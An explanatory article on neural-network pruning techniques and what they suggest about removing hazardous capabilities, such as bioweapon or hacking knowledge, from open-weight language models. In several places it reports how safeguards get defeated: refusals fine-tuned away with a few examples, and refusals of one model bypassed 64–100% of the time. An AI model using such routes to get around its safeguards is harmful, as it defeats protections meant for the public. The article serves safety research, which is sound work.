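# What neural network pruning reveals about removing dangerous capabilities

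## What does it mean to prune a network, and to remove a capability from it?

Pruning is the deletion of parts of a trained neural network, usually to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. To do it well, they had to learn how much of a network is redundant, where its abilities are located, and how quickly it recovers from damage. Their findings are now relevant to a problem in AI safety. Some models have abilities their developers don't want them to have, such as breaking into computer systems or answering questions that would help someone build a biological weapon, and anyone can download and modify a growing number of these models. A developer who wants to publish a model without such an ability has to remove it or prevent the model from learning it, and then consider whether the model could gain or regain it after release.

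### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron's output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where f might, for instance, turn every negative number into zero. Neurons sit side by side in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Language models also contain attention heads, small units that move information from one place in a text to another. For each word, a head computes how relevant the other words in view are and blends in information from the relevant ones. Heads are made of weights too. The numbers involved are very large: Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters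 (weights plus constants like b), according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Training sets the weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and for a language model that mostly means how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves each weight a little way against its gradient,

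w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small dataset, for example to make it answer questions politely. Nothing in this procedure assigns a skill to a place. Each step adjusts huge numbers of weights at once, for whatever reduces the loss.

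### How pruning works

Pruning a network means multiplying each of its weights by either 1 (keep) or 0 (delete). The network's sparsity is the share of its weights set to zero.

Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight by setting it to zero. The zeros end up scattered through the network, and ordinary hardware still stores them and multiplies by them, so the network may run no faster. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which leaves fewer numbers to store and multiply. It loses more accuracy, because a neuron that is mostly useless may still hold a few weights that matter. Some recent Nvidia and AMD chips support a compromise in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

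For someone trying to remove a dangerous capability, the choice of what to prune depends on precision rather than speed, because deleting a whole neuron also removes its contribution to any capabilities worth keeping.

Pruning usually starts with a network trained until its loss is low. The engineer estimates the saliency of each weight or unit, meaning how much the loss would rise without it, and deletes the parts with the lowest saliency. The formulas for saliency differ a good deal between methods. Accuracy normally dips after the deletion, so the engineer retrains what is left until accuracy recovers, then repeats the process until the network is small enough or stops recovering. Some methods for large language models skip the retraining because it takes so much compute. Researchers also delete parts of a network to see what stops working, which is called ablation.

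### Refusing is not the same as being unable

Most safeguards on a chat model don't delete anything from it. Developers fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests, but the information an attacker wants is still in the weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described this refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse and pointed out that attackers can write prompts that get around it.

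It helps to use "capability" for what a model can do under the best available prompting or light training, whatever it does by default. By that standard, a model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens may have lost no capability. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, scasper (2023) gathered evidence that this is the normal case. Researchers had undone the safety training of leading models by fine-tuning them on as few as ten examples, and sometimes on harmless data. He interpreted this to mean that fine-tuning adds "a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms" without changing them.

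A company that keeps a model on its own servers has safeguards outside the weights. It can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. These safeguards don't work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: users can switch off any filter outside the model, they can fine-tune the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and refusals are among the easiest things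 in the weights to remove.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025. The company's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured its abilities. The fine-tuned version still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This test is a much better guide to the risk of release than any count of refusals, because it measures what a determined user would end up with.

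### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is somewhat longer in hacking, where Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). But open models' hacking ability has risen fast. In July, British and American government evaluators gave Kimi K3 32.2% on cyberattack tests, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By October, GLM-5.3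 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for any open model (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). The same month, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to work out how to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 of computing. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*).

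### Suppression, selectivity and durability

A post by scasper lists requirements for successfully removing a capability. Its running example is a model that should be no use to a bioterrorist. Most of the requirements reduce to three tests.

Suppression means that the skill is gone however anyone tests for it. The model should fail an exam on making pathogens whether the questions are in plain English, in a language rarely seen in training, or in prompts designed to break its safeguards. By a stricter standard, the knowledge is still there if a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity can pick out the right answers, even if that knowledge never reaches the output.

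The most common test of whether a dangerous capability has been suppressed is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues described 4,157 questions, but the released set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. None of the questions is supposed to be dangerous in itself. They cover precursors to hazardous knowledge, closely related material and components of it, and experts removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after an attempt to remove the capability,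 which is decent evidence that WMDP tracks hazardous knowledge, at least in biology.

A model that scores near 25% on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Gabe M noted in a comment on scasper's post that a score well below 25% is a bad sign, because a model needs some information about which answers are right to avoid them that reliably.

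A quiz may not measure every kind of capability. scasper separates facts, tendencies and skills, and added skills at the suggestion of another commenter, Thomas Kwa, who observed that a model's coding ability does not reduce to a list of facts. WMDP mostly tests facts, whereas refusal is a tendency and breaking into a network over many steps is a skill. A model could do badly on the cybersecurity questions and still learn what it was missing as it carried out the attack.

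Selectivity means that neighbouring skills survive, so scasper's safe model should still pass a school biology exam. Machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, uses a forget set of data for what should go and a retain set for what should stay. Li and colleagues tested their own unlearning method on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its WMDP score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores dropped sharply on the MMLU subjects closest to the target, virology and computer security, and it lost introductory material that no one had wanted to remove. A broad average is therefore a poor test of selectivity, which is better checked on the subjects closest to the target.

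Durability means that the skill stays gone under further training. Regaining a removed skill through such training is called relearning, and researchers measure how much it takes in examples, training steps or computation. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make undoing them onerous. The removal was probably real if relearning takes about as much training as teaching the skill to a model that never had it. If relearning takes a hundredth as much, most of the skill was still in the model. A related term, tamper resistance, refers to how well any safeguard, including refusals, survives when someone changes the weights. Li and colleagues presented unlearning chiefly as protection for closed models, whose providers control access to the weights, so their good results on suppression leave durability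 largely untested.

The three tests can be applied to a current case, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the model, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training, saying it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of tasks, and a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. Constantin adds that Kimi K3, the predecessor, had scored 33.3%, and that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. Moonshot therefore met its modest aim, since a more capable hacking model was already available. The suppression was weak, though. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with far more training, as Moonshot explains on its Kimi site, and without the cuts that training would have added 57 points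 to the hacking score. The cuts prevented fewer than 10 of them. Presumably most of the rest came from general coding ability, which Moonshot meant to keep and did. The model scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. The test of durability is how the model scores on hacking after someone fine-tunes the public weights on the kind of data Moonshot left out.

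### Two people who want opposite things

An engineer who prunes a translation model to fit on a phone wants it to keep translating well, and if its translations get worse, she wants a little retraining to restore them. Someone removing a dangerous capability wants pruning to eliminate it, and wants it to stay gone even if someone else retrains the model.

Much of the pruning literature was written for engineers who want to make networks smaller, and the results that help them are often bad news for someone trying to remove a capability. If half the weights in a network can be deleted with no loss of accuracy, an engineer can halve the storage it needs, but the same result shows that a skill can survive the deletion of half the network. If a badly damaged network recovers after a little retraining, an engineer can prune harder, but the recovery is also a reason to expect that a removed capability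 could be relearned quickly.

Their interests partly overlap, since both want the rest of the model to keep working. Pruning also sometimes destroys abilities that the engineer never thought to measure. This is a problem for her, but he may be able to use it. scasper argued that pruning a network to preserve only some target tasks will tend to remove its other abilities, and that for this purpose forgetting "can be a feature and not a bug". He also noted that nobody had systematically studied compression as a way to remove abilities deliberately.

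The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because efficiency pruning deletes the parts that matter least across everything the network does, while capability removal targets the parts that matter most for one skill. Ideally, those parts have high saliency on the forget set and low saliency on the retain set. A network that works well without its least useful half might lose a particular skill entirely if someone deleted the right 1% of it. Compression results can therefore make a skill look harder to remove than it is.

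Findings about how pruned networks recover also don't apply directly to removed capabilities. An engineer who prunes a network usually retrains it on plenty of broad data and needs the whole network to work again. Someone trying to restore a removed capability may have a small dataset and a modest budget, but needs only that one skill back.

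## How do pruning methods decide which weights matter?

The direct way to measure a weight's saliency is to delete the weight, run the network over the data again and see how much the loss rises. This is exact, but it takes one pass over the data per weight, and a large language model has billions of weights. Pruning methods therefore estimate saliency, and what each method leaves out to save computation determines the mistakes it makes.

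### Skeletonization and magnitude pruning

One of the earliest estimates was for whole neurons. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, imagined a dial α on each neuron's output. At α = 1 the neuron works normally, and at α = 0 it is gone. They wanted to know how much the loss L rises as the dial goes from 1 to 0, and they approximated this by the slope at α = 1:

relevance of neuron i ≈ −∂L/∂αᵢ

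Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives this slope for every neuron at once. The engineer then removes the least relevant neuron.

One of the tiny test networks had four on/off inputs, A to D, and two hidden neurons. It had to switch on when A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden neuron learned the rule about A and B, and the other learned the all-off exception. Measured with the absolute error, the rule neuron's relevance averaged 1.49 and the exception neuron's 0.17, so pruning would remove the exception neuron and leave a network that was right in 15 of 16 cases. But the ranking depended on how the researchers measured error. With the squared error, which the same network used for training, it flipped, to 0.029 for the rule neuron and 0.033 for the exception neuron. This happened because the slope of the squared error shrinks as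 outputs approach their targets, and the network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases more precisely than the exception.

Magnitude pruning, which is simpler still, scores each weight by its absolute size, |w|, and deletes the smallest. It needs no data and almost no computation. This often works, since a weight near zero usually contributes little. But Mozer and Smolensky had already found that a weight's size may not reflect its relevance. In another of their networks, input A was enough to solve the task and input B's relevance was practically zero, yet the connection from B was more than a third as strong as the one from A.

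### Optimal Brain Damage

In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to replace the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency" with a score derived from the loss itself. Suppose someone changes each weight wᵢ by a small amount δᵢ. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives the change in the loss:

ΔL = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

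Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and the h's are second derivatives, which form a table called the Hessian, H. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves when weight i moves alone. The off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ measures how much moving weight j changes the gradient for weight i.

Three assumptions make the formula usable:

- Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so every gᵢ is zero and the first sum vanishes.
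- The loss is close to quadratic near that minimum, so the higher-order terms are negligible.
- The Hessian is diagonal, meaning that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the costs of deleting each one.

Only ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² is left. Deleting weight i means setting δᵢ = −wᵢ, so

saliency of weight i = ½ · hᵢᵢ · wᵢ²

Deleting a large weight can raise the loss less than deleting a small one if the loss is nearly flat in the large weight's direction and steeply curved in the small one's. If the curvature hᵢᵢ were the same for every weight, the ranking would be the same as in magnitude pruning.

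Le Cun and colleagues assumed the Hessian was diagonal because the computers of the time were limited. They were pruning a network that read handwritten digits, and its roughly 2,600 adjustable weights gave a full Hessian of about 6.5 million entries. Computing only the diagonal takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

On that network, deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart. The predicted rise in loss matched the actual rise until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone. Beyond that, the prediction was too low, which Le Cun and colleagues attributed partly to ignoring the off-diagonal terms. With retraining, they deleted about 60% of the weights and performance barely changed on the training or test data.

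They also used the scores by hand on an earlier digit network with 10,000 weights, and found to their surprise that they could remove an entire layer containing half of them. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. A rise in loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has lost a particular ability, and all of these scores estimate a rise in loss.

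### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Optimal Brain Damage scores each deletion with the other weights held fixed. A few years later, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which allows the remaining weights to change. It keeps the first two assumptions but drops the diagonal one.

Deleting weight q fixes one entry of the change, δ_q = −w_q, and the rest are free. The best deletion is the one that minimises ½ δᵀHδ, the second-order change in the loss, subject to that constraint. The standard technique is to add the constraint to the quantity being minimised, with a multiplier λ:

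½ δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and e_q is a list of zeros with a 1 in position q. The constraint then requires λ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting this back gives the correction to all the weights and the resulting cost:

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

saliency of weight q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, and the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage. But Hassibi and Stork reported that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they examined, with off-diagonal entries often as large as diagonal ones.

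Their clearest demonstration was a nine-weight network trained on XOR, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each chose a different wrong weight to remove, and retraining never brought the error back to zero, presumably because a network that small had no spare weights to take over. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose the right weight from every starting point they tried, and its correction left the network with no errors, without retraining.

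On three benchmark puzzles called the MONK's problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork also pruned a version of NETtalk, a network that pronounces English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560 with some retraining along the way. Its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. A follow-up paper, *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and Wolff, 1993), suggested that the retraining Optimal Brain Damage needs may hurt performance on new data by letting the network fit noise again.

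The drawback is the size of the Hessian, which has n² entries for a network with n weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### Two weights that do the same job

A network with two weights shows what the off-diagonal terms do. Take

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and w = (1, 1)

The 0.9 means that the two weights have nearly the same effect on the output, as they would if their inputs almost always rose and fell together. The change in the loss is

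ΔL = ½δ₁² + ½δ₂² + 0.9δ₁δ₂

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second unchanged gives δ = (−1, 0). This raises the loss by 0.5, which is also the first weight's Optimal Brain Damage score. By symmetry, the second weight also scores 0.5.

If the second weight can adjust, the calculation uses the inverse of H, which is (1/0.19) · [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]], so [H⁻¹]₁₁ = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. The Optimal Brain Surgeon score is 1/(2 × 5.26) = 0.095, and the correction is δ = (−1, +0.9). The second weight moves from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for nearly all of the deleted weight's contribution and removes 81% of the damage.

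Deleting both weights gives δ = (−1, −1). The loss rises by ½ + ½ + 0.9 = 1.9, although the two separate scores add up to only 1.0.

| What happens | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Delete one weight, leave the other at 1 | 0.5 |
| Delete one weight, move the other to 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Sum of the two separate scores | 1.0 |
| Delete both weights | 1.9 |

The remaining weights can therefore compensate for deleted ones. Optimal Brain Surgeon calculates the adjustment in one step, but ordinary retraining would also bring the surviving weight to 1.9, which is part of why damaged networks recover so readily. Deleting only one of two redundant weights does very little to remove a capability.

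Testing parts one at a time also understates the combined effect of redundant parts. Once the remaining weight has moved to 1.9, deleting it adds 1.805 to the loss, nineteen times the increase from the first deletion. A researcher who tested each deletion separately, letting the network adjust each time, would see the loss rise by 0.095 in both tests and might conclude that neither weight mattered.

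Separate scores can also overestimate the damage. If the off-diagonal entries were −0.9, the two weights would be cancelling each other out, and deleting both would increase the loss by 0.1, not the 1.0 you get by adding their separate scores. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) introduced a pruning method that chooses weights for their combined effect, and it beat other ways of choosing them at high sparsity. The method relies on a shortcut because there are far too many possible combinations to check them all.

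### First-order scores and SNIP

The formulas above omit the gradient because they assume a network trained to a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Away from a minimum, the gradient is informative, and it takes far less computation than the Hessian. Setting δ = −w in the first term of the Taylor expansion gives −w · ∂L/∂w as an estimate of the change in loss from deleting a weight.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, used the size of this quantity to prune networks before training them at all. Like Mozer and Smolensky, they put a dial on each part and took the slope, but they put it on individual connections. *SNIP* presents the score as a slope with respect to the dial. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes it out in terms of the weight:

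score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

SNIP uses the absolute value because the network is untrained. Training could use any connection that strongly affects the loss in either direction, so SNIP keeps it. Lee and colleagues used a single batch of 100 digit images to choose which 98% of the weights to delete from a randomly initialized network of 431,000 weights, then trained the rest. The pruned network misclassified 0.8% of test digits, compared with 0.9% for the full network. With 99% of the weights deleted, the error was 1.1%.

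First-order scores are also useful on fully trained models, which matters for removing capabilities. Training brings the average gradient over all the training data close to zero, but the gradient on a narrow subset, such as a few hundred biology questions, can still be substantial.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

For decades, engineers could prune crudely because they retrained the network afterwards. Some methods for large language models skip retraining, so they need a much better score of each weight's importance. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that magnitude pruning without retraining seriously damaged OPT-175B, an open language model with 175 billion parameters, once more than 10% of its weights were removed.

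SparseGPT brings back Optimal Brain Surgeon, one layer at a time. It does not ask how a deletion affects the loss. It asks how far the deletion changes that layer's output on some sample text:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

W holds the layer's original weights, Ŵ the pruned ones and X the inputs that reach the layer. The error is the squared difference between the original outputs, WX, and the pruned outputs, ŴX. Because this error is quadratic in the weights, the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact within the layer. Every output neuron in the layer shares the same Hessian, which is XXᵀ up to a constant and has only as many rows as the layer has input features.

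Each neuron loses a different set of weights, so each would still need its own matrix inverse. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by working through the weights from left to right in a fixed order. When they remove a weight, they adjust only the weights to its right. This compensates slightly less well for the removed weights, but all the neurons can share one sequence of inverses, and pruning OPT-175B takes about four hours on a single GPU.

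Perplexity is a standard score for language models, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OPT-175B scored 8.35 intact and 8.21 after SparseGPT deleted half its weights. When magnitude pruning deleted the same share, the score rose to about 43,000.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explained why magnitude fails so badly here. In large language models, a few of the signals passing between layers are about 100 times larger than the rest, and the model depends on them. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10 to the output, and a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first. Their own method, Wanda (from "weights and activations"), multiplies the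 two:

score of the weight from input j to output i = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across the sample text. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring share of the weights feeding each output neuron, and leaves the survivors unchanged.

Wanda's score follows from the older work. If you ignore the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian in SparseGPT, SparseGPT's score becomes Wanda's score squared. Wanda and SparseGPT apply Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, respectively, to the output of each layer. Wanda's shortcut loses little quality compared with SparseGPT. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 17.29, SparseGPT 7.22 and Wanda 7.26, against 5.68 for the intact model. Computing the scores took SparseGPT 203 seconds and Wanda about half a second.

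Sun and colleagues tested Wanda with a SparseGPT-style correction, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. It gave no gain at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it cut perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7. Other corrections are less consistent. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that, at 50% sparsity, adjusting the weights left by Wanda lowered perplexity from 10.60 to 7.75 for Qwen2.5-7B but raised it from 5.80 to 6.83 for LLaMA-3-70B.

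Wanda is still hard to beat at moderate sparsity. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared six pruning methods at 50% sparsity, with retraining afterwards, and unstructured Wanda produced the most accurate model. Most recent variants add something that Wanda leaves out. *F-WANDA* (2026) reweights Wanda's scores with gradient information and gained 1.6 points on MMLU, a broad exam, with LLaMA-2-7B. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) jointly scores the two sets of attention weights whose outputs the model multiplies together. Across 15 models at 50% sparsity, this cut the error in reproducing that part of the model's computation by 60% on average. The improvement in actual performance varied between models, so reproducing each part faithfully does not guarantee a good model.

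### Beyond 60% sparsity

*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why layer-by-layer methods break down beyond 50–60% sparsity. Small errors in each layer compound through the later ones, and the best sparse network may not reproduce the original's intermediate outputs at all. The paper's method, ELSA, goes back to minimizing the loss of the whole model. It keeps two copies of the weights, trains one on text, forces the other to be sparse, and pulls the two together until they agree. It chooses which weights of the sparse copy to zero using the 1989 score, an estimate of curvature times the squared weight.

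The strongest results so far come from ETAPS, which Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, introduced in October. It multiplies each weight's size by the average absolute gradient of the loss, a close relative of the SNIP score. It deletes weights in 32 stages and, after each, trains a small fraction of the survivors to compensate. These are their perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 5.5 intact:

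| Method | What it estimates | Adjusts survivors? | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Size of the weight | No | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| Wanda | Change in one layer's output | No | 77 | 6,477 |
| SparseGPT | Change in one layer's output | Yes, by formula | 28 | 1,369 |
| ELSA | Change in the whole model's loss | Yes, by training | 12 | 28 |
| ETAPS | Change in the whole model's loss | Yes, by training | 11 | 21 |

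In ablations at 90% sparsity, scoring weights by magnitude alone raised ETAPS's perplexity from 21 to 33, deleting all the pruned weights in one step raised it to 34, and leaving the remaining weights untrained raised it to 463. At this sparsity, training the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones matters far more than the choice of score.

The way they averaged the gradients also mattered. Taking the absolute value of each batch's gradient before averaging gave 21, while averaging first gave 33. Near a minimum, gradients from different batches tend to have opposite signs and cancel, so a weight that matters a great deal to several kinds of text can have an average gradient close to zero.

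The model with a perplexity of 21 was still badly damaged. Its average accuracy on seven standard tasks fell from 60% to 39%, not far above the 32–33% of the models that had collapsed completely. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not test reasoning or whether safety training survived.

### Every score depends on a dataset

Magnitude pruning uses no data, but every other score here depends on the examples the engineer supplies, because the loss, the gradients and the inputs X all come from them. SparseGPT and Wanda use 128 passages of ordinary web text, on the reasoning that a model that still handles generic text will still handle most things.

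Which weights survive pruning depends on the examples used to score them. In their SNIP experiments, Lee and colleagues scored a digit network on images of a single digit. When they used a batch of zeros, the surviving first-layer connections were mostly those from the pixels where a zero is drawn. When they used one image of an eight, the surviving connections formed the shape of an eight. In the rule-and-exception network, scoring on the exceptional case alone would rank the exception neuron as the most important.

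An engineer can therefore use the same scores to remove a capability, by computing them on a forget set instead of the web text and deleting the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest. *ConceptPrune* (2024) did this to image generators, using Wanda's score to remove the weights that scored highest for a chosen concept. Researchers have since used similar scores to target harmful behaviour in language models, usually with a second score computed on a retain set to protect the model's other abilities.

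Deleting the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest makes the estimates less reliable, because a Taylor expansion is most accurate for small changes and these are the largest changes available. Even in compression, the predictions of Le Cun and colleagues failed after 30% of the weights were deleted. Redundancy causes a different problem. If two weights hold the same piece of dangerous knowledge and either can make up for the loss of the other, a score that allows for compensation gives each only 0.095, and a tool that deletes only high scorers may leave both in place.

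## How much of a network can be deleted, and what is lost first?

In the mid-2010s, engineers found that they could delete about nine-tenths of the weights in an image classifier without making it less accurate. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, pruned AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks that sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet benchmark. They deleted the weights closest to zero, retrained the rest and repeated the process. AlexNet went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. VGG-16 went from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error rate fell from 31.50% to 31.34%.

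Han and colleagues could delete much more of AlexNet when they retrained it after pruning. Without retraining, they could delete about half of its connections without losing accuracy, but accuracy was falling by the time a third were left. One large cut followed by retraining reduced the network to a fifth of its size, and repeated rounds of pruning and retraining reduced it to a ninth. The pruned network matched the original's accuracy, but retraining it took 173 hours, more than twice the 75 hours needed to train the original.

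The spare weights were also concentrated in a few places. Two layers near VGG-16's output, in which every neuron is connected to every output of the previous layer, held 120 million of its 138 million weights, and pruning kept only 4% of them. The layers that slide small filters across the image kept about a third of their weights. In a smaller network for recognising handwritten digits, the surviving connections came mostly from the centre of the image, because the margins are blank. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on designs with a couple of oversized layers and on inputs that carried no information.

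### Attention heads and whole layers

Language models have redundant attention heads too. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French translation model without retraining it. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only 8 changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed alone, and in four of those cases the score rose. Most layers still worked with one head instead of sixteen, but keeping only the best head in the last layer of the attention that links the French output to the English input lowered the score by 13.56 points.

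Each of the other 88 heads was dispensable on its own, but they were not all dispensable together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, least important first, performance dropped sharply after about 20% were gone. BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40% before a similar drop. This is the problem of the two redundant weights on a larger scale, since each head looks useless as long as the others can compensate for its removal.

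The attention heads that mattered most on one test set also tended to matter most on another with a different kind of text. Across heads, the effects of removal on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5. This is discouraging for selective removal, because a head that matters a lot for a dangerous subject may well matter for harmless ones too.

Whole layers can go as well. Each layer of a language model adds something to a running total, x, and passes the total on:

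x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + f(x_ℓ)

If a layer's contribution f is small compared with x, the next layer receives almost the same input without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to choose which layers to delete. To remove n layers, they measured the angle between the total entering layer ℓ and the total n layers later,

d = (1/π) · arccos( x_ℓ · x_(ℓ+n) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_(ℓ+n)‖) )

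and deleted the block where the angle was smallest. Then they "healed" the join with a little fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

As Gromov and colleagues deleted layers, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Meta's Llama-2 models reached that point after losing 45–55% of their layers, Mistral 7B after 35%, Microsoft's Phi-2 after 25% and the first Qwen models, from Alibaba, after 20%. The deletable layers were mostly in the second half of the network, but the last layer was essential. The simple rule of deleting the deepest layers except the last worked about as well once the researchers had healed the model.

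*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers an explanation. It measured how skipping one layer changed what later layers computed, and found that layers in the second half depend very little on each other. It also matched the layers of a shallow model to those of an independently trained deep one, and the deep model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of depth in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, even on harder tasks.

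| Study | Network | Deleted | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | AlexNet | 89% of weights | Long | Error 42.78% → 42.77% |
| Han and colleagues | VGG-16 | 93% of weights | Repeated | Error 31.50% → 31.34% |
| Michel and colleagues | Translation model | 20% of heads | None | No noticeable loss |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT | 40% of heads | None | No noticeable loss |
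| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2 models | Just under half of layers | Brief | MMLU nearly unchanged |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 50% of weights | None | Perplexity 5.68 → 7.26 |
| Randrianantenaina and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 90% of weights | Between stages | Average accuracy 60% → 39% |

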